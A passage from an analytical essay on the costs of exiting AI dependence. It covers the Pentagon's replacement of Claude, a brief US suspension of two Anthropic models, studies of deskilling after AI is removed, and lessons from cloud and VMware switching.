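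The available models also improved in the meantime. In March a contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael said, people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Both accounts could be accurate given the six months between them, but the contractor was complaining about extra work and Michael was defending a policy he had helped make. Nobody has published a test of the old and new systems on the same tasks.

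One official told Vincent that twenty minutes with Claude on a home computer accomplished as much as four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their e-mail. GenAI.mil was also newer than the classified tools. It would have had the same restrictions with Claude on it, so the difference does not show the effect of losing Claude.

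The total cost of the removal does not seem to be public. Saunders called it "substantial" and said it included lost productivity, but gave no figure. The record does show the delay and the kinds of work done during it.

### The dispute about Maven

Accounts differ on when Maven stopped using Claude. In September Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Claude "months ago". But several sources told the BBC that Claude was still in use in early October for intelligence work, including operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). A former defence official said that such tools were not "plug and play" and that removing them would be painful. The intelligence work was most likely done in Maven, and if it was done there, Michael was wrong.

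Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, sided with Michael on television on 11 October. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar said Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google among the replacements, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He spoke after the Pentagon had confirmed that it had stopped using Claude, so his statement doesn't establish what was running in September. He also has an interest in saying the switch went smoothly, because he credits Palantir's commercial growth to customers' ability to switch models.

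The two accounts may be about different things. Maven has many users, and they did not all stop using Claude on the same day. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps had decided by 20 March not to use Claude in Maven. Sankar said that people who build applications on the system choose their own models. Palantir could therefore have made other models available and moved its own workflows to them while a few commands kept using Claude until the last moment. Neither account deserves full trust, because the BBC's sources were anonymous and Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic. The October date, when the Pentagon itself confirmed that use had ended, is safer to rely on.

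### Why others might find it harder

The Pentagon had unusual advantages in replacing Claude. It already had contracts with three other leading AI companies, all of which wanted to take Claude's place. Palantir, whose Maven-related contracts with the US government could be worth more than $1 billion, had a strong incentive to do the rebuilding well. Claude had also been on the classified networks for little more than a year when the order came, so staff still remembered how to work without it. An organisation with one small contract, no engineers of its own and five years of accumulated workflows would have none of these advantages.

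Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten defence startups backed by the investor J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work within days and were replacing it. They had a strong reason to hurry, because their largest customer had just forbidden the product. The report shows how quickly small firms can start switching, but there is no public account of how long the replacements took or how well they worked.

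A government is also unlikely to ban a model it cannot do without, so bans of this kind will tend to come from organisations that can survive them. The Pentagon's case shows that deep integration does not always make exit impossible, but it is weak evidence about the firms most likely to find exit impossible.

It offers even less evidence about withdrawal, because apart from the searches that went back to Excel, the Pentagon moved work from one AI model to others. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. He sells the system, and he may be comparing AI's best case with manual planning's worst. But if his figures are even roughly right, planning by hand at the same pace would take about a thousand times as much labour, and the Pentagon, like the insurer, could switch models but not stop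 using AI.

### Two models that vanished overnight

In June 2026 customers of two newly launched Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lost access without notice, whereas the Pentagon's staff had six months' notice. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a US government order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users the order covered, so it switched both models off for everyone (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026).

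According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that the government issued the directive because it believed somebody had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce.

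Nobody seems to have published a record of what customers did during those nineteen days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider, among other things, whether they need to check users' nationality, but it doesn't report what anyone did.

For most users the loss was probably small. Anthropic's other models kept working, so the history teacher could have switched to an older one in the same account. The insurer would barely have been affected, because its security checks take months and it could not have moved its claims system to such a new model. People who had adopted the new models for work that older ones could not do had the most to lose. That may be why cyber defenders got Mythos 5 back first.

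If the order had covered every Anthropic model, and the insurer's system had run on Claude with no second provider ready, the insurer's fifteen remaining handlers could have dealt with about a sixth of incoming claims. After nineteen days the insurer would have had a backlog of about sixteen days' claims and no approved replacement, so it would have been irreversibly dependent for that time.

Just Security notes that the US Commerce Department has often used the same power to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. Foreign governments took the order as a warning. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians in several countries described access to the best models as "critical infrastructure". In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026),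 Canadian prime minister Mark Carney blamed "overreliance on certain models" and said it is never a good idea to have only one option.

A backup model protects a user only if the same event cannot remove access to both models. The US government had also asked OpenAI to release its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. It could therefore cut off a Canadian firm with accounts at both Anthropic and OpenAI from both providers. An open-weight model that the firm had already downloaded would have been a safer backup, to the extent that it could do the job.

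### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The first national ban on a major chatbot came three years earlier. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting so much of it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes.

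The ban came without warning and applied only to Italy, which created a natural experiment. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries, using the records of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

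This looks like a large, brief loss from forced exit, but a later and larger study by Kreitmeir and Raschky did not support the finding well. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, found that less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced programmers became less productive only on routine tasks. The result changed too much with the larger sample to support a precise estimate.

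Even the first result would be weak evidence of how well people work without AI, because some of the recovery may have come from programmers who evaded the ban. ChatGPT was also only four months old, and few people had forgotten how to write code without it. The Italian ban is mainly useful as a reminder that people may keep using a model after it is banned. Anyone with an ordinary home connection could get round the ban, which would have been much harder for an analyst on a classified network.

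### When the provider retires the product

Most forced exits happen without government involvement. Providers regularly withdraw old models and services, so Verint, the call-centre company, has to replace its model about every twelve months. What a firm loses in these cases is mostly engineering time.

A firm may have to rewrite a lot of code even when it stays with the same provider, as with OpenAI's Assistants API. Developers used this service to build chatbots. They created an "assistant", which combined a model with instructions and tools, and OpenAI stored each user's conversation in a "thread" so that developers did not have to. To get an answer, the developer's program started a "run" on the thread and checked repeatedly until the run finished. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it would shut down the service on 26 August 2026 and told developers to move to its newer Responses API.

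Developers could move their instructions and tool descriptions largely unchanged, but not the code around them. They had to recreate each assistant as a saved prompt in OpenAI's dashboard, replace threads with a new kind of stored conversation, and rewrite the part of the program that started runs and waited for them to finish. OpenAI offered no automatic tool for moving old threads, and suggested in its migration guide that developers start new chats in the new format and copy old ones across as needed. Developers who had kept their own copy of every conversation had much less to do than those who had left them all with OpenAI.

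A year's notice is generous compared with June's order, and no developer needed a new contract or a new security review of the supplier. But a shutdown like this also gives customers less reason to stay with the provider. If moving a chatbot to a rival costs a firm £30,000 and staying is free, switching makes sense only if the rival's service is worth over £30,000 more to the firm. If staying means spending £20,000 to rewrite the chatbot for OpenAI's new service, that threshold falls to £10,000.

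A jump in departures around the date of a shutdown would be evidence that switching costs had kept customers from leaving earlier. OpenAI must know how many of its Assistants API customers moved to the Responses API and how many stopped sending requests.

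## Doing the work without AI: habits and lost skills

The Pentagon's staff hardly tried working without AI, beyond a few searches in Excel. Giving up AI depends on whether people can still do the work themselves and whether they are willing to. Changing provider helps with neither. Researchers have studied both by giving people AI help, taking it away and measuring what they do next.

### Colonoscopists with the software switched off

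Colonoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and their skill is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish clinics began using AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. After the software arrived in late 2021, whether it was on depended on the appointment date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

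The comparison covers only examinations without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, the 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the study measures the loss of an existing skill. According to Fortune (2025), the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on the software.

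*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections: the patients differed before and after, the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and secondary measures did not fall significantly. Budzyń and colleagues partly dealt with the first objection by adjusting for the patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas found per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the fall only narrowly missed statistical significance. Detection of the most dangerous adenomas did not decline, but the doctors found only about six per hundred examinations, too few to reveal a modest change. A more serious problem is that the study had no comparison group, so something else that changed between autumn and winter could explain the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in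 clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

A Norwegian trial that shares an author with the Polish study came closer to testing recovery. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

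| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly between the start and the end. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range of change excludes a drop as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may be temporary, because the study measured the Polish doctors while they were still using AI on other days.

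That would be good news for anyone planning to stop using AI, but the trial can't confirm it. It has no unaided examinations from the period when the doctors were using AI, so nobody knows whether their unaided performance declined and recovered or never declined. The software also didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they had little reason to rely on it.

### Skills that people never gain

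A beginner who relies on AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this for Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored about four points lower out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations) and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors.

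Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But these groups are tiny and chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have been the ones who asked only about concepts. Shen and Tamkin did not retest anyone, so it is unknown how quickly the weaker group could have caught up.

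Larger trials in schools had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews one with about a thousand high-school students. A plain GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. In another trial, 120 students took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally, so the effect can last for weeks.

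Other trials found no harm, or even a benefit. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had studied with AI did better on a test without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Fan reports that the first gain was 0.27 standard deviations and was concentrated among students who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may account for some of the difference.

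*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that using AI on a task harmed later performance, among either more or less educated people. But its follow-up questions were about the task people had just finished, so they tested memory of that task more than the ability to do a new one. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles improved with or without AI help. They improved less when the help was cheap to request, but the difference was not statistically significant.

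Fan concludes that the effects range from clearly negative to clearly positive, probably depending on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, and that no study supports a claim about whole populations. For the question of what happens when AI is withdrawn, the trials are mostly useful as evidence about future staff. The history teacher could go back to planning lessons herself, but a new colleague who has always had an assistant may never have learned how.

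### Giving up sooner

People may also try less hard after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, each taking about fifteen minutes. One group solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the answers, while a control group worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem and were not penalised for wrong answers.

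| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the first experiment. They excluded people who could not solve at least three of the early problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that check by asking the AI for the answers. The second version used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

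Adults don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so these experiments did not measure skill loss from disuse. The control group had practised on eleven or twelve problems that the AI group could have the AI answer, which could explain some of the gap. Liu and colleagues think that quick answers also change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, which fits that idea, but they might have given up sooner anyway. The participants' pay did not depend on their answers, whereas a claims handler with customers waiting has stronger reasons to persist. The researchers tested everyone immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

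### Developers who would not work without AI

Some people who can work without AI refuse to. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this when it tried to update an experiment. In early 2025 it had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. For the new study, which began that August, 57 developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

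An increased share of the developers METR approached did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

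Developers who always use AI may still be able to work without it, and these developers had a median of ten years' experience. When they did work without AI, they lost little time on average. METR estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new ones, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR considers both estimates too low, because the developers kept the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time out of the study.

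Habit is only one explanation for the refusals. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and the tools had improved between the two studies. METR thinks developers refused mainly because they expected AI to save them more time than before. One developer said they avoided listing tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty by hand. Someone who had never formed the habit of using AI might also refuse to do those tasks by hand.

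In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in a second pilot despite explicit warnings. This clue has the same weakness, because they may have been unable to resist or may just have wanted to finish and get paid.

Workers who are unwilling to work without AI are an easier problem than workers who no longer can, because higher pay can often persuade them. METR, for example, is considering shorter experiments with higher pay. A firm that stopped using AI would also have to pay its staff enough to accept slower and duller work, or lose some of them to firms that still used it. The higher wages would make stopping more expensive, but they would make dependence irreversible only if the firm couldn't afford them.

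### Attachment to a model

For some users, the hardest thing to give up may be the AI's companionship. The history teacher, for example, may not want to stop talking to her assistant about her father.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model that many ChatGPT users had talked to for over a year. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users protested again.

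These protests show that some people cared a great deal about one model. They are poor evidence of how many felt that way, since people who don't mind a change rarely complain. They also don't show that anyone was unable to leave. In 2025 the model came back before anybody could see how its users would have adjusted. Following the same people after the 2026 retirement would show whether their distress faded and whether they moved to a rival or stayed with ChatGPT.

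*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* offers a theory of why leaving an AI service might be psychologically hard. In human relationships both sides forget, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. An AI service can keep everything while the person forgets most of it, so only the service can reconstruct their shared history. The paper argues that this gives the service's owner power over the user and makes the user more dependent. It predicts that these effects are stronger in long relationships and on serious matters such as health, and weaker where people can see and delete what the service has stored.

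Research on human memory supports the theory's starting point, that people forget most everyday conversations within days or weeks. The paper presents no data on its predictions about dependence, which it offers as propositions for other researchers to test. Downloading an archive should weaken the effect, because the user could then look up the shared history without the service. The GPT-4o protests don't fit the theory especially well. Users kept their accounts and old conversations when the model changed, so they probably missed its manner more than its memory of them.

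### What a firm can no longer do

A firm can lose the ability to do a job even if none of its former employees has forgotten how. To handle its present volume by hand, the travel insurer would need each of its fifteen remaining claims handlers to train five recruits. If ten more left, the remaining five would have to train seventeen each, so each departure adds more to the difficulty of giving up AI than the one before.

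Some firms have brought people back. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. That year the Commonwealth Bank of Australia also reversed a decision to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. Both companies changed course fairly quickly and kept using AI, and plenty of people outside the firms could do the work. These cases show that a firm can reverse part of the change while there are still experienced people to hire.

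The supply of people who can do the work without AI depends on training juniors. Fan cites two studies which found that firms adopting AI had cut junior hiring, and several economic models in which automating entry-level work takes away juniors' means of learning from experienced colleagues. The damage would appear slowly, because a firm that stops hiring juniors still has its senior staff until they retire. An insurer that stops training claims handlers can recruit from its competitors, but if they all stop, the industry may not notice the shortage until it needs people who can work without AI.

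Some procedures may exist only in the agent that carries them out. The insurer's agent follows written instructions, but they can't cover every claim, and the model decides the rest itself. New handlers could read every instruction and still not know how the firm has been treating a case such as a cancellation caused by a sick dog. Staff who have only worked beside the agent may also struggle to find its mistakes, if Shen and Tamkin's result on errors applies to claims. The insurer could guard against this by having its handlers decide a sample of claims by hand each month and record where they disagree with the agent.

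The volume of work may be the hardest obstacle. METR's developer described a tenfold difference between working with and without AI, and Palantir's figures for military planning implied a thousandfold one. Hiring could not make up for differences that large. But a firm can also stop using AI by doing less work. At its old volume, the insurer would need 45 handlers instead of 90, but it would lose half its business. Its dependence is then irreversible only if it could not survive at that size.

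### When losing a skill is safe

People have given up many skills to machines without much regret. A commentator on the Polish study, quoted by The Hospitalist, pointed to millions of such machines and said that "mostly, we have benefited as a society". In a response published by the Science Media Centre, an expert asked who cares if doctors lose some skill as long as more cancer is found. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that people working with AI are often more capable than they were alone, and that research on earlier technologies mostly suggests they caused no lasting harm.

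The reply is strongest where the tool stays available and users can choose among suppliers. Calculators meet both conditions because many companies make them, they work without a connection, and nobody can switch them off remotely. An AI service can disappear overnight, as Fable 5 did in June 2026. Competition protects users if one provider fails or raises its prices, but not if a government order covers all of them. A downloaded open-weight model is closer to a calculator in these respects.

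People still need the skills to check a tool, even if the tool is always available. The expert response that argued for indifference also included an objection to it, that an unsupervised, biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale. Liu and colleagues add that fractions and reading are worth learning even if a machine can do them, because algebra and critical reasoning build on them.

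Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to explain why calculators are safe and more general AI may not be. Skill, H, runs from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people hand over to the AI. Skill changes at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which requires some existing skill and some work that people still do themselves. The second is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε, set to 0.01, lets complete beginners learn slowly. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and when others delegate. In simulations, people kept over 80% of full skill while the AI's ability was below 0.8 of an expert's, but only 16% when it reached 0.9. A tool as narrow as a calculator stays in the range where people keep most of their skill.

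Park and colleagues call the loss nearly irreversible, with a recovery time of around 1/(αε). That assumes recovery continues at its slow initial pace, but in their equation learning speeds up as skill returns. If a year of working without AI takes someone from half of full skill to nine-tenths, the same equation takes a complete beginner to the halfway point in about two years, while 1/(αε) gives 46 years. In the model, people stay unskilled mainly because the AI is still available and better than they are, so they never practise. This suits the reply, since the loss does little harm while the tool is available, but two years is far too long for an insurer with two weeks' notice.

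The model also suggests requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI, which preserved 92% more skill in the simulations than letting them choose. The Polish clinics give reason to doubt this benefit. After the software arrived, their doctors did 47% of the examinations in the study without it, yet their detection rate still fell by a fifth. Park and colleagues used that fall to set the model's forgetting rate for medicine at 2% a week, but that rate produces such a fall only if the doctors had stopped unaided work completely. Either regular practice protects skill less well than the model predicts, or the doctors kept their skill but looked less carefully on days without the software.

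## What cloud and enterprise software show about leaving a supplier

Firms relied on outside computing suppliers for decades before they used AI, and many have tried to leave one. Their experience is mostly of switching from one supplier to another, because a firm that changes its cloud provider or office software seldom has to have people do the work again.

The best measurements of switching costs come from cloud computing, where companies rent out storage, processing and software in their own data centres. In the UK and the European Economic Area, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each have 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure. Google is third, with 5% to 10%.

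### How few customers change cloud provider

In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority finished an investigation of the cloud market. Its *Summary of final decision* (2025) concluded that competition was not working well and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year.

The CMA's *Appendix H* explains the count. AWS, Microsoft and Google supplied the names and yearly spending of customers who spent more than $1,000 a year. The CMA counted a customer as having switched if it met three tests:

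1. Its spending with one provider fell by at least 85% from one year to the next.
2. The same name, or one almost identical, appeared in another provider's records.
3. Its spending there rose by at least 60% of the amount it had cut.

| Year | Customers who switched | All customers | Share of customers | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 41 | 36,310 | 0.11% | 0.008% |
| 2021 | 38 | 42,325 | 0.09% | 0.009% |
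| 2022 | 41 | 47,031 | 0.09% | 0.13% |

The exact figures are uncertain. The CMA's provisional *Appendix H* put the share of customers that switched at about 0.9%, roughly nine times the later figure, and a single customer accounted for more than half of the revenue that moved in 2022. The CMA asks readers to rely only on the general magnitude, which is very low in both versions.

The CMA's method also misses several kinds of exit. A large customer that moves in stages over two or three years may never show an 85% fall in one year. The data leave out smaller providers such as Oracle and IBM, as well as customers who went back to running their own computers. A firm that moved one important system and left the rest would not count either, so the method would probably record no switch if the travel insurer moved only its claims system.

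Using several clouds was more common than switching providers, but large customers spent most of their money with one provider. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern among firms using several AI models on Azure.

Low switching rates do not prove lock-in, since satisfied customers stay too. Some of the large customers quoted in the CMA's *Appendix O* had never thought of leaving because their provider met their needs. One of them was broadly satisfied at first but later reported "less recognition of existing footprint" and commercial terms that tied it in more tightly. That is roughly how hold-up would look to a customer, although it is one firm's account.

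A 1993 study by the economist Shane Greenstein came closer to separating the two explanations. He analysed US federal agencies' purchases of mainframes, the large central computers of the time. An agency was more likely to buy from a vendor it had bought from before, even after he controlled for other reasons why that vendor might suit it. This is evidence of state dependence, though he could control only for reasons he could measure. Greenstein also found that agencies considered whether a new system was compatible with their existing machines. So a vendor whose new product is incompatible with its old one should lose some of its advantage, as OpenAI may have done by closing the Assistants API.

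### Moving the data and rebuilding the system

Cloud companies traditionally charged customers little or nothing to bring data in but charged them an egress fee to take it out. Politicians and rival providers have complained about egress fees for years, but in research that the CMA commissioned from Jigsaw, customers cited technical difficulty more often than fees as a reason not to switch. One customer told the CMA that egress fees had never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill, and that the main burden of switching was time and effort.

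Egress fees mattered more to customers with a lot of stored data. One customer moving from Google to AWS said the fees affected which data it took. The fees also mattered to customers who wanted to use two clouds together, because those customers pay each time data moves between them. One estimated that its egress fees for running two clouds would be ten times those for a single move.

Customers' bills can't show how much the fees deterred them. As the CMA's *Appendix M* points out, a customer who thinks the fees are too high will avoid moving data and so will pay very little in fees. The CMA therefore modelled the cost of hypothetical moves. Surveys of people who have changed AI vendor similarly leave out everyone who considered switching and gave up.

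The technical barriers come from differences between the clouds. Each company's databases, security controls and other services have their own features and interfaces, so a program written around one company's services has to be partly rewritten to use another's. Staff who know one cloud well also have to learn the new one.

Early in 2024, Google, AWS and Microsoft began waiving egress fees for customers who were leaving, ahead of an EU ban on such charges from January 2027. The waivers described in the CMA's *Appendix N* were narrow. Customers had to apply, usually before moving anything, and then had 60 days to finish. AWS and Google gave enough credit to move the stored data once, but the CMA thought customers would run the old and new systems side by side for a while and move some data more than once.

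The waiver removed the fees and left the other barriers in place, so its effect on switching could show how much the fees had mattered. But the CMA's count of customers who switched ends before the waiver began. If the technical work was the main obstacle, as most customers said, the waiver will have changed little.

### What followed the investigation

The CMA's investigators recommended that its board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow the CMA to set binding rules for them. AWS told ITPro, in *‘Misses the mark’*, that the report "disregards clear evidence of robust competition". In March 2026 Microsoft, in *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice*, called the market "intensely competitive" and noted that Google had recently grown faster than either of its larger rivals. Google's growth is consistent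 with the CMA's finding. UK cloud spending has grown by nearly 30% a year, so Google can grow quickly on new work while almost nobody leaves AWS or Microsoft.

The board chose voluntary changes instead of an investigation, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). AWS and Microsoft extended free egress to at least 180 days and agreed to cover customers leaving a single service. They also agreed to connect their data centres to each other's and to Google's, and to take requests from rivals for better links. Tech Policy Press's *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* described the commitments as non-binding. Mark Boost, who runs the smaller British cloud company Civo, said in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that voluntary arrangements "will not provide real impact".

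In October 2026 the CMA checked progress. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both companies had dropped fees for customers who move their data out and had begun linking their data centres to rivals'. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move a running system from one cloud to another. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) adds that in November the regulator began asking developers about access management and Kubernetes, a widely used program for running applications on many machines. With the fees gone, the remaining complaints are about technical work, which customers had raised all along. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation.

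The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would give strategic market status to Microsoft's business software, which includes Windows and Office. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027. If the status is confirmed, one of the first things the CMA would examine is whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft replied that all its products, including Copilot, are open and interoperable.

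### Broadcom and VMware

The CMA's evidence is about customers whose suppliers mostly behaved predictably. VMware's customers found out what can happen when a supplier changes hands.

VMware makes software that divides one physical server into many virtual machines, each of which acts like a separate computer. Large organisations run thousands of these machines. The chip and software company Broadcom bought VMware in November 2023 and within weeks stopped selling permanent licences. Customers had to buy subscriptions instead, which bundled products that many of them had not used.

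Most published figures for the price increases come from aggrieved customers. CISPE, a trade association of European cloud companies, reported increases of between 800% and 1,500% among firms that build their services on VMware. AT&T, which ran about 75,000 virtual machines on the software, sued Broadcom in August 2024, saying it was refusing to renew support for licences AT&T already owned unless AT&T also bought subscriptions. In an e-mail filed in court, an AT&T executive put the proposed increase at 1,050% in one year. In 2025 the supermarket chain Tesco sued for at least £100 million, also over support for licences it had already bought. Firms that go to court are unlikely to be typical, and large customers with more bargaining power may have settled quietly for much less.

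AT&T estimated in the same e-mail that leaving VMware would cost $40 million to $50 million and would quickly pay for itself. It had the money and a good reason to leave, but it still needed Broadcom's support during the move, because losing security fixes on 75,000 machines partway through would have been dangerous. The companies settled in late 2024 on undisclosed terms.

A Dutch case showed even more clearly that time matters. Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that runs the country's main roads and waterways, wanted to leave VMware but could not do so before its support ended. In June 2025 a court in The Hague ordered Broadcom to keep supporting the agency for up to two years while it moved. Without the order, the agency would have been locked in because it lacked the time to move, however much it was willing to spend.

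The research firm Gartner estimated that an organisation with 2,000 or more virtual machines would need 18 to 48 months to leave, at a cost of $300 to $3,000 per machine. At those rates, a firm with 2,000 machines would pay between $600,000 and $6 million. AT&T's estimate works out at roughly $530 to $670 per machine, towards the lower end of Gartner's range.

Nobody has a firm count of the customers who left VMware. Broadcom said in September 2025 that more than 90% of its 10,000 largest customers had bought its main subscription bundle. Gartner expected about 35% of the work running on VMware to move elsewhere by 2028. Both could be right, because a customer who needs three years to leave has to buy a three-year subscription first. Broadcom's figure doesn't show how many of those customers were planning to leave.

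Until customers had time to move, Broadcom could therefore charge them far more than they would otherwise have paid. An AI provider could do the same to the insurer if the insurer's security checks on a replacement took longer than the notice it received. The insurer could protect itself by approving a second provider in advance, or by signing a contract that fixed the price for long enough to approve one.

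### Exits that organisations tried

In 2003 Munich decided to move its office computers from Microsoft Windows to Linux, a free operating system. The city developed its own version, LiMux, and finished moving nearly 15,000 computers in 2013. It calculated that it had saved more than €10 million compared with staying on Microsoft's products, although a study for Microsoft disputed the calculation.

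In November 2017 Munich's council voted to return to Windows, at an estimated cost of about €50 million for some 29,000 computers. Staff had complained about slow machines and about documents that looked wrong when other offices opened them, and some specialist programs had never run on Linux. However, the head of the city's IT service saw no compelling technical reason to return, consultants blamed many of the problems on how the city organised its IT, and the mayor was a known admirer of Microsoft.

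Whichever explanation one prefers, the switch kept causing Munich small problems every day, because nearly everyone the city exchanged files with still used Microsoft's software. Each new complaint gave the council another reason to reverse the decision.

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is now attempting something similar. In 2025 it moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's e-mail software to open-source programs in about six months. By December, about 80% of its workplaces outside the tax administration had replaced Microsoft Office with the free LibreOffice. The state expected to save more than €15 million a year in licences, against a one-off investment of €9 million in 2026. On those figures the investment would pay for itself in about seven months, but they are the state's own and leave out the hours staff spend getting used to new programs. Most of the other 20% of workplaces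 depended on specialist programs that work only with Word or Excel, which was also one of Munich's problems.
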